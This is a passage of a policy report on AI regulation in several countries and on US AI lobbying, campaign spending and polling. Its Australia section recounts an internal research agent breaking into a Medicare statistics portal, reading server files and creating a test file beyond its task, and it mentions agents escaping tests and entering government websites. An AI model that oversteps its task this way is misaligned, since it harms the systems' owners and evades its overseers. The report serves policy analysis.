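The original bill also left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations. In November 2023 the government proposed amendments that listed high-impact uses and added duties for general-purpose systems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged Parliament to pass the bill quickly. Critics said the government had consulted too little and the ministry promoting the AI industry should not also regulate it.

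The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended. After that year's election, the new minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said the government would focus more on economic benefits and less on regulation.

### Japan and China

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion law that deliberately imposes few duties. The law set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. The government can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance, but the law contains no fines. Its supporters wanted to encourage AI use in Japan, which had been slow to adopt it, and they expected existing laws to deal with most harm. An official could ask a developer why its agent had attacked another company, but the developer could refuse to answer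 without penalty under this law.

The Standing Committee of China's national legislature, the National People's Congress, amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The amendment, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not require developers to test their agents or report escapes.

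The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses the danger that AI systems could escape human control. A national standards committee and a cybersecurity agency published the framework as guidance, but it may still influence companies because regulators can turn guidance into binding standards without waiting for the legislature.

### How an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal

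Australia's parliament considered binding rules well before the Medicare incident. A Senate committee's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended a dedicated law on high-risk AI that explicitly included general-purpose models. In their *Dissenting report*, opposition senators McGrath and Reynolds wanted any policy to protect national security and cyber security without limiting AI's opportunities. The Australian Government (2026) did not table its response until April 2026.

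The Australian government abandoned its proposal for mandatory guardrails. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied instead on existing privacy, consumer and workplace law and created an AI Safety Institute with no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed this approach because AI has such varied uses. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared the approach to regulating drones with road rules, because agents carry out tasks as well as generate text.

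The incident began early on 19 June 2026, Australian time. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

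The portal let anyone request published statistics. The agent got the server to carry out instructions sent through that public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. This appears to follow the same pattern as the Hugging Face breach, where agents given a legitimate task used unauthorised means to complete it.

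OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. It notified the government on 10 September by emailing an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message about 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September.

The government was also slow to pass on the information. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September, nine days after the email. An official briefing had described the breach as low impact and without regulatory implications. Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to make it public unless both parties agreed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September, more than three months after it happened.

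A reporting deadline would have addressed only part of this delay. If Australia had had the 72-hour rule proposed in America's FRONTIER Act, and the 72 hours had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August. But nearly eight weeks had already passed since the break-in, and no deadline can start until the company notices what its agent has done. The government would also have needed a designated office to receive the report and alert others.

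### The October hearing

A parliamentary inquiry was already under way. Both houses had set up a Joint Select Committee on AI on 20 August, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The committee's remit emphasised productivity, barriers to adoption and workforce skills, but also included cyber security and national security (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026).

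On 6 October the committee questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in Sydney. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Sam Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had learned that it was better to share partial information.

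Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Kwon's admission strongly supports putting the reporting duty on developers, because victims may not know about a breach.

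OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would support mandatory disclosure. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been trying to invent its own standard for when to notify people, and that the law should decide this instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Anthropic said it had found no breaches of Australian government systems by its own agents. The companies' support may be sincere, but a reporting duty is also one of the less burdensome rules Australia could impose on them, because it would not require them to delay a model or stop a test.

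A separate Senate inquiry into AI and data centres, led by Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens, had also asked Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to appear. She wanted them to discuss "effective, lasting regulation", according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026).

On 12 October the joint committee's Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and her Liberal deputy, Jonno Duniam, wrote to Albanese. They recommended independent audits of leading AI companies and clear deadlines for reporting incidents, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. They also wanted Australia's signals intelligence agency to have early access to any frontier model trained in the country. The letter was significant because the Liberals belong to the Coalition, whose senators had dissented in 2024.

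### The law Australia plans to write

The government had changed course on AI legislation before it knew about the breach. In July, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton's *AI in Australia's interests* promised a set of Australian standards for AI. According to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, the plan at first mostly concerned data centres' energy use and payment for creative work.

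On 10 November the government added mandatory safety rules for frontier AI companies. Companies that want to operate in Australia would have to do the following, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026):

- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
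- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish and maintain a safety and security framework
- adapt as standards change

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The duties would cover every stage of development, which is important because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one. They would apply only to companies operating in Australia, which could leave a gap because an agent from a foreign laboratory with no Australian business could still attack an Australian website.

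The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach. One was to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. Unlike the EU's definition of a serious incident, such a requirement could cover dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused much harm.

Another recommendation was to consider reforming the criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone at the company intended the conduct, a requirement that is the main obstacle to prosecution under ordinary hacking laws.

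A court applying the offence to the Medicare breach would first have to decide whether the agent's conduct was harmful, which is doubtful because Albanese called the direct implications minor. It would then consider whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps. The prosecution could point out that the agent lacked the usual safeguards and could reach live government websites, and that OpenAI had noticed other agents escaping from tests in May. OpenAI would probably reply that nobody had foreseen an attack during research into medical spending.

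Nobody has been charged under existing law. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, although several Australian experts had called for a prosecution. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

The committee's final report made 46 recommendations, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The report proposed placing independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, much as Marius Hobbhahn had suggested to the US Senate. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through the network of national AI safety institutes. They would then avoid having separate inspectors in every country, but Australia would depend on what foreign institutes can see and are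 willing to share.

The committee also wanted to stop regulators from basing penalties on certain information that a company has to report about possible unauthorised activity, though they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. This should make companies less afraid to report early. It could also make penalties rare, because in cases like the Medicare breach the company holds nearly all the evidence.

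The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would be qualified to test the models and investigate incidents. The government had not published draft legislation by early December. It planned to announce more details by the end of the year and introduce the standards in Parliament in 2027.

### Britain's postponed bill

Britain's Labour government promised a law on frontier AI in July 2024. In the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for each session of Parliament, the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. A draft was due by the end of that year, but 20 months later the government had published neither a bill nor a consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). The 2026 speech still contained no dedicated AI bill, but it proposed letting companies test new products,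 including AI, under relaxed rules, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

Britain relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models with their developers' consent. The institute has considerable expertise but no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

Members of Parliament who wanted binding rules had to propose their own. By December 2025, ControlAI, the group that endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act as a first step, had persuaded more than 100 MPs and peers to support binding rules on the most powerful systems. It then drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026.

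The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Officials would have to judge whether a system could defeat the authorities, which they can't safely test. They would not have to compare it with human intelligence, as they sometimes would under the Sanders–Casar bill.

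An agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal would almost certainly fall outside this ban. The bill's second power could matter sooner, because it would let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that might contribute to superintelligence, which could include large amounts of computing power. Britain would still have little control over training in other countries, so the bill also calls for an international prohibition.

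Few private members' bills become law. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to make much progress after its second reading, scheduled for 13 November, because the government did not support it. The article also reports that the government had rejected the idea of a kill switch. A British order could cut off a model's users in Britain, but it might not stop the model from running on servers abroad.

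### The committees' case for a British law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both houses, called for a comprehensive AI law on 14 September. Sobel chairs the committee, so its report is not entirely independent of his bill. In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee argued that British law applies to AI mainly at the point of use, so the burden falls on the businesses that use a system rather than on its designers, and regulators cannot test a system before its release or block it.

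Most of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' report on AI regulation is about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the report also discusses models that behave in ways their developers can't fully predict, and cites OpenAI's July incident as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. The committee recommended a single regulator and stricter duties for riskier systems. Its proposed prohibitions also cover developing very powerful AI systems, with the details to be decided after a public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026).

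The government responded cautiously at first. A spokesperson said that AI was advancing at an extraordinary pace and that Britain had the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reported Sobel's argument that a wait-and-see approach means noticing growing risks too late.

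A second committee made a more specific proposal in November. The Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, according to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Under the proposal, a new regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, block deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. The power to pause a test would be particularly relevant to escaped agents. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the EU's rules clearly provides that power.

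Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The committee found that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it. It wanted ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, since they answer to Parliament, with the AI Security Institute providing the evidence. It also argued that safeguards would help the economy, because businesses would be more willing to use AI they could trust.

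### Amendments, pledges and the prime minister's guardrails

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill offered a quicker route to new rules because it was already in the House of Lords. Lord Tarassenko cited the Hugging Face breach when he proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. Lord Birt wanted a single cyber regulator because the bill covers only 12 infrastructure sectors. The government rejected the idea of a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

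In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that Britain was likely to suffer an attack like Australia's. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said the government would consider using the cyber bill to improve reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She also warned that a reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

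Australia's experience supports her warning. Services Australia did not know that an agent had entered its portal until OpenAI told it, so a reporting duty that applied only to victims would have produced no report in June, July or August.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people might not be able to control. He called for international agreement on four guardrails, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse.

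Burnham wants to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to be transparent and work with the AI Security Institute. An international agreement could cover developers that a British law could not. But until governments agree on one and put it into their own laws, companies can decline his request, and the institute still cannot compel them to cooperate.

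## Lobbying, campaign money and public opinion, 2023 to 2026

In the United States, lobbyists and campaign donors have tried to influence Congress on AI. Two networks of political committees, one favoring stricter AI rules and the other favoring lighter ones, spent about $117 million on the 2026 elections. Most Americans told pollsters they wanted safeguards, but they were less united on whether companies should slow down, pause or stop.

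### Safety groups, unions and populists

Safety groups agree that voluntary promises are not enough, but they want different things from Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute favour mandatory audits of frontier developers. Encode, a student-founded group, has worked mainly on state laws. The Future of Life Institute has supported duties on developers and a federal shutdown power. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence, and Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development.

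Some business leaders want similar rules. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, called in November for compulsory incident reports, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

In October 2025 the analysts Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged AI safety advocates to accept broad preemption of state AI laws in return for federal rules on frontier AI. They expected public concern about children and jobs to crowd out concern about frontier safety, and thought the industry's new political committees would further weaken the advocates' position. Shakeel Hashim replied in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that voters already wanted regulation, and that advocates who abandoned the groups campaigning on children and jobs would have no allies in later fights. Over the following year, data centres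 and jobs did take much of the public's attention, but the industry's committees turned out to be less intimidating than Ball and Leicht had feared.

Unions are involved mainly out of concern about jobs. The AFL-CIO opposes limits on states' power to regulate AI, and union members are among the backers of the political committee Guardrails Alliance, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

Populists on the right and left have also found common ground. In September, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined a Washington forum called the Pro-Human Assembly, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Sanders complained there that a handful of the richest people in the world make virtually all the decisions about AI. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an AI bill of rights, which failed to pass. Some Republicans resist preemption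 to protect their own states' rules, whatever they think about misaligned agents.

### Companies, investors and trade groups

The AI companies don't lobby as a bloc, and some have changed position.

Anthropic has been the most willing to support regulation. It opposed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and paid for campaigns to elect supporters of stricter rules. But its draft bill in October 2026 included preemption of state laws. When safety advocates objected, the company promised to revise the draft.

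In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the government ease regulation in exchange for the company's cooperation, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). By September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive was among those calling for slower development. Meanwhile its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to the network that wants lighter rules. He backed out of donating another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story.

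Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and lobbies on export controls, which affect its sales to China. Meta set up its own political committees for state races. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $1.9 million in spending by Meta's committees and $65 million in two other committees that had not yet spent anything. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", according to AP. He put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, but he has many business and political interests, so that sum can't be treated as spending on AI policy.

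The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has been the investor most active in opposing strict rules. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members are technology companies, wants one national standard in place of state laws. It estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the association's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption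 and how much adoption raises productivity. CCIA also opposes individual state bills. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

Free-market institutes such as R Street and Cato often oppose the same bills as the industry does, but they mainly argue that officials could abuse new powers or write rules that quickly become outdated.

### What companies spent on lobbying

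Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must file quarterly reports on their spending. The figures in the first column of the table come from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), except for OpenAI's, which comes from PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). The second column combines figures from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

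| Company | July to September 2023 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least $50,000 | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $380,000 for the whole year | $1.53 million |
| Apple | $1.8 million | $3.1 million |
| Microsoft | $2.3 million | At least $2 million in every quarter since 2021 |
| Google | $3 million | Regularly more than $3 million a quarter |

Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying in one quarter of 2026, compared with $640,000 in all of 2024. Within three years, the AI companies' lobbying spending has caught up with that of some much larger technology firms.

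The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight put combined lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, though the individual figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under a tax-law definition of lobbying, while Anthropic and OpenAI use the narrower definition in the lobbying law.

Reports also disagree about how quickly OpenAI's spending grew. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives $2.22 million for the first half of 2026 and calls this nearly double the amount for an earlier period. A year earlier, PYMNTS had cited the same newspaper for $1.8 million in the first half of 2025, which would make the increase about 23%.

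The disclosures list the subjects companies lobbied on but not the positions they took. OpenAI reported lobbying on cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models, safety oversight, copyright, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Anthropic's list included children's online safety, chip exports and the cost of electricity for data centres. Exame points out that a company may support some clauses of a bill named in its filing and oppose others, and that the filing doesn't show whether the lobbying worked.

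Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that the companies wanted both to deter regulation and to win government policies that support the industry. In the election, supporters of stricter rules spent more on AI campaigns than their main opponents did, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI claimed that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

### The rival campaign committees

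The largest super PAC opposing strict AI rules is Leading the Future, which began in August 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on advertising for or against candidates, as long as it does not coordinate with their campaigns. Leading the Future has a Democratic arm called Think Big, a Republican arm called American Mission, and a nonprofit, Build American AI, that doesn't have to name its donors.

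By the end of March 2026, Leading the Future had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, so four people gave about 99% of the total. The network claimed larger sums, including $140 million in commitments. Pledges and gifts to the nonprofit may explain some of the difference.

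Public First formed in response. Its leaders are two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Republican Chris Stewart of Utah. Anthropic had given the network $20 million by March, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) later reported that the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

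Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June. It had nearly $400,000 in cash at the end of that month, while Leading the Future's network had about $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

The table shows some of the main races. The amounts come from Bloomberg, Miller and colleagues, and TechCrunch figures in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

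| Candidate and race | Spending by AI committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D), New York House primary | Leading the Future, $8 million against; Public First, $15 million for | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee (D), North Carolina House primary | Public First, over $1.6 million for | Won narrowly |
| Scott Wiener (D), California House seat | Public First, $3 million to a committee supporting him | Won |
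| Darline Graham (R), South Carolina Senate seat | Leading the Future's network, $4.1 million to $4.8 million for | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R), Montana House seat | Leading the Future, over $500,000 for; Guardrails Alliance, over $1 million against | Lost |
| Jimmy Gomez (D), California House seat | Guardrails Alliance, over $1 million against | Lost |
| Byron Donalds (R), Florida governor | Leading the Future, over $2 million for; Public First also ran advertisements for him | Won |

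### What the results can and cannot show

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) won, with two races still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Public First supported 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. Leading the Future mostly chose candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway, so these rates do not measure the effect of the money. The Intercept found that just 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

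The Bores primary is the best-known result. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and his loss might make other legislators more cautious. But Public First spent almost twice as much to help him, so the result isn't evidence that the side with more money wins. The race may also have hurt the winning side. It mobilised safety advocates, and it was followed by the employees' protests that led Brockman to cancel his donation. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again.

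Graham's and Flint's losses are equally weak evidence that voters punish candidates backed by AI money. Democrats won across the country that day, including in places where these committees spent nothing.

Candidates who win with a donor's money may not vote as the donor wants. Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Donors may still gain access to the people they helped elect. This access is more useful to a bill's opponents than to its supporters, because opponents need to stop the bill at only one stage. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's spending.

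### What the public told pollsters

By September 2026 many Americans were worried about extreme risks from AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that a firm called Public First conducted the Politico poll. This firm is a London company unconnected with the American campaign network of the same name.

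The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports one by AP and the research centre NORC. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a fifth poll, by the progressive firm Data for Progress, which asked about the Sanders–Casar plan. The table compares shortened versions of the polls' questions about policy and the pace of AI development.

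| Pollster | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | US adults | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% yes, 9% no |
| AP-NORC | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults, online | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
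| Politico | 2,064 adults, online | Should AI development pause to reduce risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters | Should the law pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose |

Support for safety standards is much stronger than support for a pause, and question wording affects both. Quinnipiac found 86% support even though its question mentioned slower development, which makes its result fairly convincing. The Data for Progress question combined a ban with a pause, so respondents who wanted only one of them could not say so. It also described the pause as temporary. This may help explain why support was 20 points higher than in the Politico poll, though the two firms also sampled different groups.

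A total and permanent stop to AI development is unpopular. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down unless China slows down too.

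In an October study by Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). However, most people have never had to define the term, and they may picture something quite different from the systems a bill would ban.

Of these polls, AP-NORC's is the most relevant to shutdown powers. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. That answer is compatible with shutdown by a company-controlled switch, a department's order or a judge's ruling, so it doesn't favour any one of the competing bills.

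Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous agents doing so. Many of those who want rules may therefore be thinking of weapons, fraud or surveillance rather than misaligned agents.

### The November exit polls

In one exit poll, 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice of candidate for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. In an NBC poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Supporters of regulation have treated such figures as a mandate.

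The 56% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question asked about AI and data centres together. A voter angry about electricity bills and one afraid of escaped agents would give the same answer. Over 40 local measures to restrict data centres passed, but none would require a developer to test a model. However, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good also tended to oppose a data centre in their own community.

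In polls published by CBS News (2026), voters could also name as many major factors as they liked. About nine in ten chose government corruption, and about as many chose the cost of living. When voters had to pick a single issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a similar result from the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people. About 4 in 10 of those voters wanted to express opposition to President Trump.

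Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. AI as an issue may have helped Democrats in some races, but the exit polls can't show that it decided control of Congress.

### Do companies support safety rules to shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Some critics suspect that the largest AI companies want safety rules because smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow them. Compliance can take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If audits and reports cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 40% for one with $50 million.

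Supporters of the rules reply that most bills exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act would require audits only from developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and a company that spends that much can afford an auditor.

Political spending also counts against the theory as a general explanation. If safety rules reliably protected the leading companies, OpenAI's president would have had little reason to give millions to a network that opposes such rules. Anthropic paid for campaigns to elect Bores and Wiener, whose state laws impose duties on Anthropic. The Financial Times reported that companies increased their lobbying partly to prevent tougher regulation.

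Critics reasonably argue that Anthropic loses little when the law makes its competitors publish safety plans and test their models, because it already does both. Developers of open-weight models could lose the most, particularly if the law requires them to be able to shut their models down. Anthropic could sincerely believe in the rules and still profit from them.

The theory is more useful for judging particular clauses. Preemption and antitrust protection would benefit large companies even if safety did not improve, so legislators have good reason to ask for more evidence when companies request either. A duty to report escaped agents, by contrast, gives large developers no obvious advantage over small ones.

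### Do safety groups depend on a few donors?

The industry's supporters sometimes portray safety groups as the project of a few wealthy people, and there is some truth in this. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, and the anonymous tracker lists another $30 million from undisclosed sources. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars to the Future of Life Institute.

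Safety groups can reply that their opponents rely on even fewer donors, since four gave nearly all of Leading the Future's money up to March, but this doesn't excuse the safety groups' own concentrated funding. They can also cite the 86% of adults who support independent safety standards, though those adults don't necessarily support the bills that these groups favour.

It matters more whether donors control what the groups and their candidates say. The best available test came in October, when Anthropic's draft bill leaked and Bores criticised it, even though a network partly funded by Anthropic had spent $15 million trying to elect him. He had already lost his primary, so he risked less than a sitting member of Congress would have. The influence of undisclosed donations is harder to assess, because outsiders can't compare a group's positions with the interests of donors they can't identify.
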